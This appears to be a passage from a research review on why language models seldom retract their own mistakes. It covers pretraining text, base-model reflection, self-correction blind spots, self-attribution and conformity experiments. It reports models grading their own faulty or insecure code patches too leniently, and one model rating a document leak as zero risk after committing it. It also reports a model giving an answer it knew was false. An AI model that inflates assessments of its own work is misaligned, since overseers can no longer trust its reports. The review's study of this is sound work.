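Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, come closest to counting retractions in pretraining text. They sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages, and used the model Qwen2.5-32B to count four behaviours in each document. These included verification, or checking a result, and backtracking, which they define as explicitly revising an approach after detecting an error, as in "This approach won't work because...". Both were infrequent, even though mathematical pages should be a good place to find them.

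The explanation from edited text predicts this, but counts of backtracking only loosely measure retraction. A writer who tries a substitution, sees that it leads nowhere and tries another has backtracked without writing anything false. Gandhi and colleagues also measured average occurrences per document, and a page with no backtracking may contain no errors. They do not describe comparing Qwen's counts with human readers' counts, which matters given what Kou and colleagues found about automated judges.

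Mathematical pages also leave out the kinds of text most likely to preserve corrections. A speaker cannot delete a wrong word, so a faithful transcript will contain phrases like "on Tuesday, sorry, Wednesday". People often correct a chat message in the next one. A forum post may end with "Edit: I was wrong about the second part". But many transcribers tidy up what people said, and corrections in a forum thread often come from somebody else, so those threads give a model few examples of self-correction.

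Researchers who study dialogue have labelled self-corrections in small collections of conversations. *The BURCHAK corpus* (2017) contains 177 typed conversations about visual objects, with 2,454 turns. The researchers recorded them with a chat tool designed to produce something close to face-to-face talk, and annotated where participants corrected themselves within a turn. Labels like these could give a rate of self-correction for one kind of conversation, but they cover corrected misspellings as well as changes of mind about the content, and the collection is tiny compared with a pretraining dataset. There appears to be no general count of retractions in forum threads, transcripts or chat logs.

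### What models do before post-training

Without such a count, researchers can look at what models have learned from pretraining text. If that text contained no corrections, a base model should be poor at continuing after a mistake followed by the word "Wait". *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested this on OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It used 40 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining) from versions with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

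They adapted six existing tests:

- BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of verbal, logical and mathematical puzzles
- CruxEval-I, which asks what input would make a short program produce a given output
- CruxEval-O, which asks what output a program produces
- GSM8K, a set of school word problems
- GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of GSM8K
- TriviaQA, which asks general knowledge questions

For most of the tests, the researchers had a stronger model, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, plant small mistakes in a correct working so that it led to a wrong answer. They gave a checkpoint the question and the faulty working, added "Wait," and let it continue. In 231 of the 240 combinations of test and checkpoint, the checkpoint reached the right answer at least once. Accuracy rose with the amount of pretraining computation, and its correlation with the logarithm of that amount averaged 0.76.

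The ability to correct errors appeared early in training. After 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the eventual total, a 7-billion-parameter model continued one puzzle with "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." By 4 trillion tokens, the same model could correct some errors on all six tests.

"At least once" is a very easy standard to meet, since the GSM8K version alone contains 9,070 faulty workings. Essential AI also counted every right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned the mistake, so some of the successes could be lucky guesses. The trend is better evidence, and it also held for right answers in which the model explicitly acknowledged an error, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.86. The classifier that identified these acknowledgements produced few false positives but missed between 24% and 39% of those that human annotators had marked, so the true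 number of acknowledgements is probably higher.

The researchers then repeated the test with the models' own errors. They kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly, and again added "Wait," to the model's answer. The models reached the right answer at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations. More pretraining made them considerably more likely to acknowledge a mistake, but on most of the tests it improved their final answers only modestly. The selection left only the hardest questions, so it is unfair to compare this success rate with the higher one for planted errors and treat the gap as evidence for exposure bias.

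In both tests the researchers supplied the word "Wait,", so the models were not retracting unprompted. Essential AI examined how much that word mattered by varying it on GSM8K-Platinum. With nothing added, later checkpoints still did better than earlier ones, but they did so by working around the mistake without mentioning it. Adding "Wait, I made a mistake" raised accuracy a great deal. Adding only "Wait," gave results in between, which fitted a simple formula:

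accuracy with "Wait," = e × a + (1 − e) × b

Here e is the share of cases in which the model acknowledges an error after "Wait,", a is its accuracy after the full admission, and b is the share of problems it gets right, without mentioning the mistake, when the researchers add nothing. With invented values of 40% for e, 50% for a and 5% for b, the formula gives 23%. So "Wait," helped when it led the model to admit the mistake, and otherwise made almost no difference. A base model can make good use of an admission once one is in the text. The remaining question is how often it will write one by itself.

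Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that a base model almost never retracts a mistake. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and searched its answers for 17 words and phrases such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider". About 0.6% of the answers contained one. The model solved only 27.5% of the problems, so even if every match were a real retraction in a wrong answer, fewer than 1% of its wrong answers would contain one.

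The true share may be even lower. In the example that Zhu and colleagues present as representative, the model writes a step headed "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences", but the printed lines contain no statement that an earlier step was wrong. The model finishes with the answer 2 instead of the correct answer, 504.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the model's own working with a reasoning model's, cut off just before it wrote "wait". The base model now wrote a marker in 18.6% of cases, 31 times as often. It may have noticed something doubtful in the working, or it may have continued in the same style, since a working that begins "Okay, so I need to..." reads like someone thinking aloud. Many of the workings probably contained no error by that point, because reasoning models often write "wait" before checking a result that turns out to be right. The 18.6%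 therefore measures the model's readiness to reconsider more than its ability to find mistakes.

Pretraining leaves a model with some ability to correct errors, so editing cannot have removed every example from which a model could learn to do so. But editing may have made corrections so rare that a model seldom begins one. Rewards for confident answers cannot be the whole cause, because Qwen2.5-1.5B almost never reconsidered its answers before any post-training. Exposure bias and difficulty in detecting errors remain possible causes, the latter because a small model that fails most of the problems may not detect where it went wrong.

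Differences between base models suggest that the training text matters. Gandhi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B with Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen checked its results and backtracked far more often. Llama 3.1 70B, more than 20 times as large, still backtracked little, so size alone does not explain the difference. But much of what Qwen wrote was like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". This rejects an attempt without using any of the usual markers of a change of course, and it retracts nothing, because 8 × 35 is 280.

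### Reasoning models' output in newer training text

These inferences depend on base models having learned about corrections from people. That assumption is becoming less safe. Developers now add reasoning models' traces to pretraining text, and more traces are ending up on the web, so a base model could have learned to write "Wait" from another model.

Kou and colleagues traced the word through 120 models and checkpoints by having them solve MATH-500 problems and counting how often they wrote it.

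| Base model or checkpoint | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after the first stage of pretraining | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.5, four sizes | 0.93 to 1.96 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after mid-training | 4.03 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.18 |
| MiMo 7B | 4.95 |

OLMo-3 gives the clearest comparison because both checkpoints come from the same model. Its rate rose a hundredfold during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining in which Ai2 added reasoning models' workings to the data. The base versions of SmolLM3 and MiMo had also seen reasoning data. Kou and colleagues point out that the OLMo-3 comparison ties the change to a stage of training but not to particular documents. The earlier OLMo-3 checkpoint is also a weak baseline because it solved only 0.1% of the problems and may have written little that resembled a solution.

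This problem probably doesn't affect Essential AI's result. Ai2 released the first OLMo-2 models in November 2024, two months after OpenAI introduced o1 and before DeepSeek-R1 made long reasoning traces widely available. The early examples Essential AI quotes, including the forgotten cow, all come from the first stage of pretraining. OLMo-2 7B occasionally writes "wait", but only about one twenty-fifth as often as OLMo-3 after mid-training.

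The 0.6% figure looks safe as well. Qwen2.5 came out in the same month as o1, and Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in more than 400,000 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter base model. Zhu and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their answers averaged about 1,500 tokens and one marker in 0.6% of them comes to roughly 0.004 per 1,000 tokens. The same test on a Qwen3.5 base model would give a much higher figure, but it would be hard to tell how much of the habit came from human writing.

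Kou and colleagues' data also bear on exposure bias, which predicts that a model should learn to recover from its errors once it practises on its own output. They examined 18 models made by applying reward-based training directly to base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 still wrote the word less than once in 20,000 tokens. Other openings, such as "hmm" and "hold on", did not take its place. The models may have learned to make fewer errors, or to correct them without comment, but practice alone did not teach them to announce a correction. OLMo-3 already wrote "wait" about 5 times per 1,000 tokens when a similar kind of training began, and its rate rose to nearly 13.

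The one exception started from Qwen3-4B, whose base version wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote it about once in 3,400 tokens, mostly to correct itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect the habit was already latent in the base model. Alibaba had increased the share of reasoning and synthetic data in one stage of Qwen3's pretraining, but its report doesn't make clear whether that data included reasoning models' chains of thought.

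## Experiments that attribute the same error to the model or to someone else

If writers delete their own mistakes but correct other people's in reviews, forum replies and marked homework, a model trained on their text should correct other people's mistakes more readily than its own. Several experiments test this by keeping the error the same and changing only where it appears or who is named as its author.

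### The same mistake in the question and in the answer

Tsui put each error in two places. In one version the user's message contains both the question and a wrong answer ("What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3"), and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question. Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's own turn, and the model continues from there. Most closed models don't allow this second step, so the main test used 14 open models that answer without a long working-out. It had three sets of errors:

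- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with answers that are off by one or pick the wrong one of two options.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school word problems, each with a step-by-step solution in which GPT-4.1 planted one mistake.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that a language model had really made.

Tsui summarises the difference between the two versions as the self-correction blind spot:

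blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025 on which the test could be run, reached the right final answer on 99.7% of the SCLI5 questions when the error was the user's and 42.7% when it was in its own response. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. On the other two sets its blind spot was 33% and 34%, for an average of 41.4% across all three. The 14 open models averaged 64.5%.

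| Average accuracy of the 14 open models | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's response | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the model's response, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% without further training (last row). "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Essential AI found a similar effect in base models, so the ability to recover after "Wait" seems to exist before post-training, but these assistants were not using it on their own.

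The figures for "Wait" may overstate how well the models correct errors, because every response in the test contains one. A model that dropped its answer whenever "Wait" appeared would do well on this test but badly on responses that were already correct. About half of the SCLI5 questions have only two options, so a model can get them right just by switching answers. The rise on GSM8K-SC, from 18.3% to 79.6%, is stronger evidence because the model has to work out the right number.

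The 64.5% average also covers very different models. On SCLI5, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own response, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the model corrects few of the user's errors. Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89% on PRM800K-SC, but it reached the right answer in only 18% of cases when the error was the user's and in 2% when the error was its own. Moving the error from the user's message to the model's response therefore accounts for about 16 additional failures per 100 errors, while the model failed on 82 even when the error was the user's.

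Ignorance does not explain why a model fixes an error in one position but not in the other. Exposure bias does not easily explain the difference either, because the model did not write the error in either version. Difficulty in detecting errors could still explain it in a weaker form, since a model replying to a user can solve the problem again from the start and may find the error only by doing so.

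### Silence, turn position and the model's own errors

Moving an error from the model's response to the user's message changes more than who appears to have made it. A model that answers a user starts a new turn and has to write something, and a user who supplies an answer along with the question presumably wants it checked. When the error is in the model's own response, that response is often already complete, so the natural continuation is to stop. This is the case with 1 + 1 and with a problem from PRM800K-SC that Tsui prints, in which the planted solution counts the ways to seat a committee of eleven around a table and ends with 7,200 instead of the correct 28,800.

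Tsui's score treats silence, active defence and a failed attempt at correction alike, so a model that admits the mistake but then miscalculates gets no credit. Yang and Jia found that adding a single "is" could double Llama's retraction rate, which suggests that retraction may depend heavily on whether the model keeps writing. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the author's role from the position of the turn, and limits the conclusions to the "conversational role" of the text.

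The planted errors are also easier to correct than the ones models make. Tsui took errors that three models with seven or eight billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Without the two hardest sources of problems, the figures for mathematics rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

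Tsui treats 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that these models had the knowledge to catch, because a model that fails to correct an error in a user's message may still have the knowledge to do so. But the bound could be too high, since a second attempt at a question sometimes succeeds by luck, even if the model has not noticed the mistake. One of the figures, 5.3% for Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions, comes from 76 cases and has a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points.

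Small models failed to correct most real errors, no matter whose they appeared to be. This is partly because a model's own errors come from questions that are hard for it. The test of planted errors shows that where an error appears can stop a model from using knowledge it has, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

### When a model can see its first answer

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B about a city's latitude, then let it reconsider its answer. In the shown condition, the model could see its first answer in the conversation. In the hidden condition, the letters "xx" replaced that answer. This removed the first answer completely, whereas no experimenter could erase a person's memory of what they had said.

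The message that invited Gemma to reconsider also described advice from another, fictitious model. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was replaced by "xx", and the adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. The overall rates of change, 13.1% with the first answer visible and 32.5% with it hidden, average over all of these cases. The comparison is simplest in the trials with no advice, where Gemma never changed its first answer when it was visible. When the answer was hidden, Gemma sometimes gave a different one, because sampling is random and small changes to a prompt affect the result.

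Opposing advice gives a harder test, and the researchers repeated it with three other models.

| Model | Changed its answer, first answer visible | Changed its answer, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% |

Even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, kept its answer when that answer was visible. When given advice, GPT-4o changed its answer almost equally often whether the answer was visible or hidden. Without advice, however, it too almost never changed a visible answer (0.7% of the time, compared with 35.2% when the answer was hidden).

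Kumaran and colleagues also measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. Seeing its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer contained no new information about the city, since the model had produced it from the same knowledge. Ortega and colleagues' account of self-delusion, in which a model treats its own choice as evidence, predicts this pattern.

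The researchers also tested whether Gemma was copying the visible letter without rereading the question. They gave it a task it always got right, choosing the even number from a pair of two-digit numbers, and in some trials replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was reading the question. Another control tested whether text in the context outweighs what a model has learned in training. For this, the researchers invented the cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still changed its answer much less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

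The parity task also suggests a limit on the effect, because Gemma usually dropped the visible answer when it was plainly wrong. The latitude questions were harder, with an accuracy of about 75%, so an earlier answer could more easily influence the final one.

### Was it Gemma's own answer that mattered?

When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size, Gemma changed that answer in 33.2% of trials where it was visible and 31.3% where it was hidden. The difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that the effect comes from a drive for self-consistency and not from the mere presence of an answer.

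But the new prompt both named a different author and said that this author's accuracy was unknown. A model that weighted answers by the reliability of their source would have good reason to ignore such an answer, even if it had no attachment to its own. A better control would have given the other model's accuracy as about 75%, the same as Gemma's. If the effect had returned, it would have meant that Gemma was treating the earlier answer as evidence. If it had not, the case that Gemma was committed to its own choice would be much stronger.

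The response to opposing advice is also a problem for any account based on stubbornness. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

This is a drop of 17 points, and the model should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as the rule requires. In this example, its confidence would fall 43 points, to 37%, and it would switch answers. It gave supporting advice 1.1 times the ideal weight. It tended to switch even when the prompt described the adviser as no better than chance, unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

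Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight even when its first answer was visible, by a factor of 2.0 after the researchers adjusted for the confidence it gained from seeing that answer. Stubbornness alone would have made it give the advice too little weight, so two opposing effects are involved. Seeing an earlier answer makes the model more confident, and any contradiction makes it less confident. This would explain how a model can build on a mistake throughout a response and then abandon it at the first objection.

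In these experiments, Gemma answered only "a" or "b" and gave no reasons. The experiments show a model keeping its answer after a user has invited it to change, which is a weaker form of defense than inventing support for the answer.

### Models that grade their own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical case in *Self-Attribution Bias*, in which a model produces work and then judges it. They compared three formats. In the baseline, the work appears in a user's message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, the work appears in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produces the work and rates it in one response.

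The researchers also varied who had actually done the work. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The main tasks were repairing real software and using tools, for example to handle email.

For the repairs, the software's own tests showed which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its patches in the baseline, a randomly chosen working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. That chance fell to 92% in the previous-turn format and 89% in the same-turn format, mostly because GPT-5 gave faulty patches higher ratings than before. Its ratings of working patches also rose, but by less.

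In another test, the researchers hid comments encouraging insecure programming in the code and kept only the patches that followed those comments. In one format, models were five times as likely to approve these patches when they were presented as the models' own work. A few risk ratings also went from one extreme to the other. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 after it had leaked the document. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the bias.

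The bias was strongest when the model had actually written what it was rating. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its score stayed at 0.99 even when the patch appeared in Sonnet's own earlier turn. Khullar and colleagues infer that the prompt's wording does not cause the bias, because a harsher-sounding baseline would have lowered the ratings of another model's patches too. They leave the cause open, but suspect that a model somehow recognises its own output and that having produced it works as a commitment. The conversation may also still contain whatever misled the model into writing a bad patch, and that might not mislead a different model.

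In Khullar and colleagues' baseline format, telling a model that it had written an insecure patch, or that another model had, usually moved its rating by less than half a point out of ten. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' result, where a sentence about authorship removed the effect. But Khullar and colleagues told the model it had written text that appeared in a user's message, while Kumaran and colleagues told the model it had not written an answer that it would otherwise have taken as its own. Perhaps a statement about authorship can stop a model from treating text as its own but can't make it start.

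Khullar and colleagues' results also help to interpret Tsui's. Both studies put errors that the model had not made into its own turn. Tsui found that models corrected these errors much less often than errors in a user's message. Claude Sonnet 4, however, judged GPT-5's faulty patches equally well in its own turn and in the user's, possibly because Khullar and colleagues asked for the judgement in a new message. Gemma also usually dropped a planted wrong answer about even numbers once a new message invited it to reconsider. The tasks and models differ, but together these results suggest that much of the difference Tsui found arises because models don't start checking unprompted, and less of it because they favour whatever is in their own turn. Models also seem to favour errors they really made somewhat.

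### Dissonance and sunk costs

Psychologists study how people stick to what they have said or done, and some have repeated their experiments on language models. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked it to ignore the essay and rate him on four questions using its broad knowledge. The ratings still followed the essay's position. In a second study, the researchers either told GPT-4o which kind of essay to write or told it that it could choose freely, although one kind would be more useful to them. People change their attitudes more after such a choice, and theories of cognitive dissonance attribute this to discomfort at having freely argued against their own view.

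GPT-4o showed the same pattern. The ratings after the two kinds of essay differed by 3.2 standard deviations when the model had no choice and by 4.2 when it had a choice. Essay quality did not explain the difference. Lehr and colleagues accept that a positive essay in the context might make any later text more positive, but argue that this effect should be equally strong with and without a choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self.

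Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times. In half of the conditions they supplied the essay in the user's message instead of having GPT-4o write it. The ratings followed the slant of the essay in every case, whoever had written it. Cummins and colleagues also argue that an effect of choice is no evidence of a self, because everything a model writes depends on its context and small changes of wording often have large and unintuitive effects. But they did not test the effect of choice, because the study they repeated did not compare essays written by choice with essays written on instruction. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, respond that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and report new data that they say invalidate the criticism.

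The effect of choice may have a simpler explanation, which neither side proposes. An essay that someone chose to write is better evidence of their opinion than one they were told to write. A model that predicts how the author of the text so far would answer should therefore shift its answers further towards the essay's position when the essay was freely chosen. This inference requires no discomfort, and most readers would make it about a stranger.

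Studies of sunk costs give weaker support for a human-like drive. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a 1976 experiment in which people put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. With $20 million to divide, OpenAI's o4-mini instead gave a failing division less when it had made the first investment itself (an average of $4.65 million) than when a predecessor had ($5.18 million).

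Barkett and colleagues did get strong escalation in other settings. Two copies of the model that deliberated as equals escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. In another study, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a division for over two decades, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce. It gave the failing division an average of 69% of the money. The stock options alone gave this character a reason to keep investing, and the prompt described a leader confronting sunk costs, so the result may show only that the model can play such a person.

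Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to distinguish a standing bias from a performed one by running each experiment with and without the experiment's name in the prompt. Sunk costs did not affect gpt-oss-120B in either version, but its behaviour in Solomon Asch's conformity experiment depended on whether the prompt named the experiment. Asch had actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines, and about a third of the real participants went along with them.

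When Bose did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group, but it did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt called the experiment a replication of Asch's study. The rate was 39.2% in a version that replaced the lines with invented symbols. In some responses, the model stated the correct answer and then gave the group's. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either version. Bose cautions that the name may have acted as an instruction, and has not yet tested what a wrong name would do. Still, the result shows that a model can give an answer it has just identified as false because the situation calls for that answer.

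### A separate drive or a pattern learned from text

Any drive for consistency in a model must come from its training, so this explanation overlaps with the idea that the model learned a pattern from text. It is more useful to distinguish a general preference for the model's own earlier words from a habit of continuing each kind of text as its usual author would. A general preference should appear across tasks and be hard to switch off, while a habit should depend on how certain the matter is, what sort of speaker the text suggests and what normally comes next.

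Most of the evidence fits the habit explanation better. Gemma gave up wrong answers about even numbers, and o4-mini abandoned its own failed investment. In another of Bose's tests, gpt-oss-120B ignored a misleading number when asked about a fact it had learned, but relied on the number almost entirely when asked about an invented quantity. Earlier text seems to influence a model most when it has little other information to use, as Ortega and colleagues' account predicts.

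Khullar and colleagues' results are the main exception. GPT-5's patches fooled Claude Sonnet 4 less well than Claude's own patches did, even when they were placed in Claude's turn. If models simply trusted whatever appeared in their own turn, both should have worked about equally well. Something about having produced the text seems to matter, and a general habit of writing coherently does not explain it. In other cases, including the essays about Putin, the pressure to write coherently seems to be enough, and a separate attachment to the model's own choices adds little.

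None of these experiments included a base model, so they cannot show when in training the effects arise. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too sensitive to opposing advice, and propose a comparison with models that have not had this training. The same comparison would be useful for the planted errors. A base model has not been trained to treat one side of a conversation as its own, so if it also corrected only the user's mistakes, the pattern would have to come from the way people correct one another in ordinary text.

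## Experiments that leave errors in the context

Researchers can vary how many errors a conversation already contains. If exposure bias makes models handle flawed text badly, a model with more errors in its history should make more errors next, even on a task it would otherwise get right.

### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) introduces a task that requires no planning or knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 five-letter words an integer between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user sends a word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with only the new total. In a version with two words per turn, "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31) make 57, and "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) in the next turn bring the total to −39.

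All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, so the mistakes were not just a small, constant error rate adding up over many turns. Either long contexts make the task harder whatever they contain, or the errors in them make it harder.

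Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with totals of their own, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier totals were right, any drop since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. When they kept the length the same and raised the share of wrong totals, any further drop had to come from the errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier totals were right, and it kept falling as the share of errors rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

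Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the new total follows from the previous one, whether or not the previous one was right. Suppose the true total is 57, the altered history shows 60, and the next word is worth 10. A reply of 70 counts as correct even though the true total is now 67. This rule prevents a planted error from being counted again each time the model carries it forward, but it also means that a model that silently corrects the error and replies 67 is marked wrong.

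Larger models stayed accurate over longer histories, but earlier errors still affected them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Earlier turns would then act as examples, and a history with many wrong answers would lead the model to produce more of them. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from examples, which would explain why increasing model size didn't remove the effect.

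### Why thinking helped

Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, writing out their reasoning before each answer. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many earlier totals were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. Alternatively, the chat format may help by removing the reasoning from earlier turns, so that the model approaches each turn afresh.

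Exposure bias predicts the first of these effects, because reinforcement learning gives a model practice on its own output. But DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were also trained with reinforcement learning, and they still self-conditioned. Other results suggest that the contents of the history matter. Gemma 3 12B, answering without thinking first, did better when it could see only the last few turns, although this shortened the context as well as removing errors. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step, with their earlier reasoning left in the conversation, still self-conditioned. That test is harder to interpret, because an error planted in an answer either contradicts the reasoning or requires an error in the reasoning too.

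Sinha and colleagues read the thinking models' reasoning and found no references to earlier totals. A model that ignores those totals has to add up all the numbers again, which gives the true total. After a planted error, the scoring rule counts the true total as wrong, so it is unclear how the thinking models scored so well.

Asking models to check the previous total before each turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled up its context and its accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

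Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks. They judged that earlier errors had led to more errors in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates, because people can often disagree about whether a step was a mistake.

### Carrying an error forward without adding new ones

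In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored several parts of a long task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, received 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write the record's number in the sequence, copy a code, add two integers and copy another string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's replies, including any mistakes, stayed in the conversation. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

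The model numbered all 8,000 records correctly on both machines. It got the code or the sum wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. This rate was 1.3 times as high after step 200 as before on one machine and 1.5 times as high on the other, but neither increase was clearly different from no change. The model did get worse at spotting duplicates, missing more repeats from long ago and raising more false alarms. This happened even in runs with no earlier errors of any kind, where the error rate on one machine rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The counts are small, but they suggest that accuracy can fall over a long task without earlier errors causing it.

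Serval then planted an error by changing the record number in the model's latest reply, around step 100, to one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still exactly 10 too high when he checked 16 to 20 steps later, so it had neither corrected the error nor made new counting errors. Sinha and colleagues' rule would have scored all those later replies as correct. The result is weak evidence of a model defending an error, because the task requires it to count on from the previous number.

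In another test, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record. The numbering then went wrong in every run, with wrong numbers in 63% of replies on one machine and 68% on the other. Yet the model made no more mistakes with codes and sums than without the extra text (0.75 and 0.96 times as many, with upper limits of 1.2 and 1.6). If a history full of errors made a model imitate a careless writer in general, it should have made more mistakes with the sums too. Self-conditioning may therefore be limited to errors of the same kind, at least in this model, but adding two integers may be too easy to reveal a small effect.

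### Copying a wrong answer

The running-total task can show that a model makes more errors after seeing errors, but not whether it copies them. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted specific wrong answers and checked whether models repeated them. In one version, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the wrong answer appears in the assistant's earlier turn, and the user asks the same question again without comment. They usually planted the model's own most common wrong answer.

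They report that such errors cut performance by an average of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are relative drops, and the averages conceal large differences. The mathematics test consisted of 43 problems about shapes:

| Model | No planted error | Wrong answer in two assistant turns | Wrong answer suggested once by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
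| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

GPT-4.1 lost almost two thirds of its correct answers after errors in the assistant's turns, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 6%. To test coding, Nam and colleagues gave each model 50 problems it had failed on its first attempt. Five copies of a wrong program in the assistant's turns reduced the success rate by 36%, and a single wrong program from the user reduced it by 45%. Because each model was tested only on problems it had failed before, the figures don't show how much errors harm coding in general.

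These tests used more errors from the assistant than from the user, but a test of three small open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions used equal numbers. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 58% to 48% after one wrong answer from the assistant, and to 28% after one from the user. Gemma 2 2B fell from 41% to 24% after the assistant's error and 21% after the user's, and Qwen3-4B fell from 65% to 59% and 50%. In all three models, repeating the assistant's error five times lowered accuracy more than giving it once.

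If the model were loyal to its own answers, the assistant's errors should have misled it more than the user's suggestion did. But the design makes the opposite result more likely, because the suggestion is in the message the model is answering, and a user who repeats a question may seem to doubt the first answer. The result is also compatible with the blind spot Tsui found, because Tsui had the model continue its own response, whereas both versions of this experiment had it start a new reply.

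Opinions were an exception. On controversial questions, the three large models switched to the opposite view in 28% of responses when the assistant had already stated that view twice, and in 18% when the user stated it once. The difference in repetition may explain some of this gap, but a model also cannot check an opinion as it can a calculation, so its earlier answer may count for more. Kumaran and colleagues' results on the latitude questions and parity task suggested the same.

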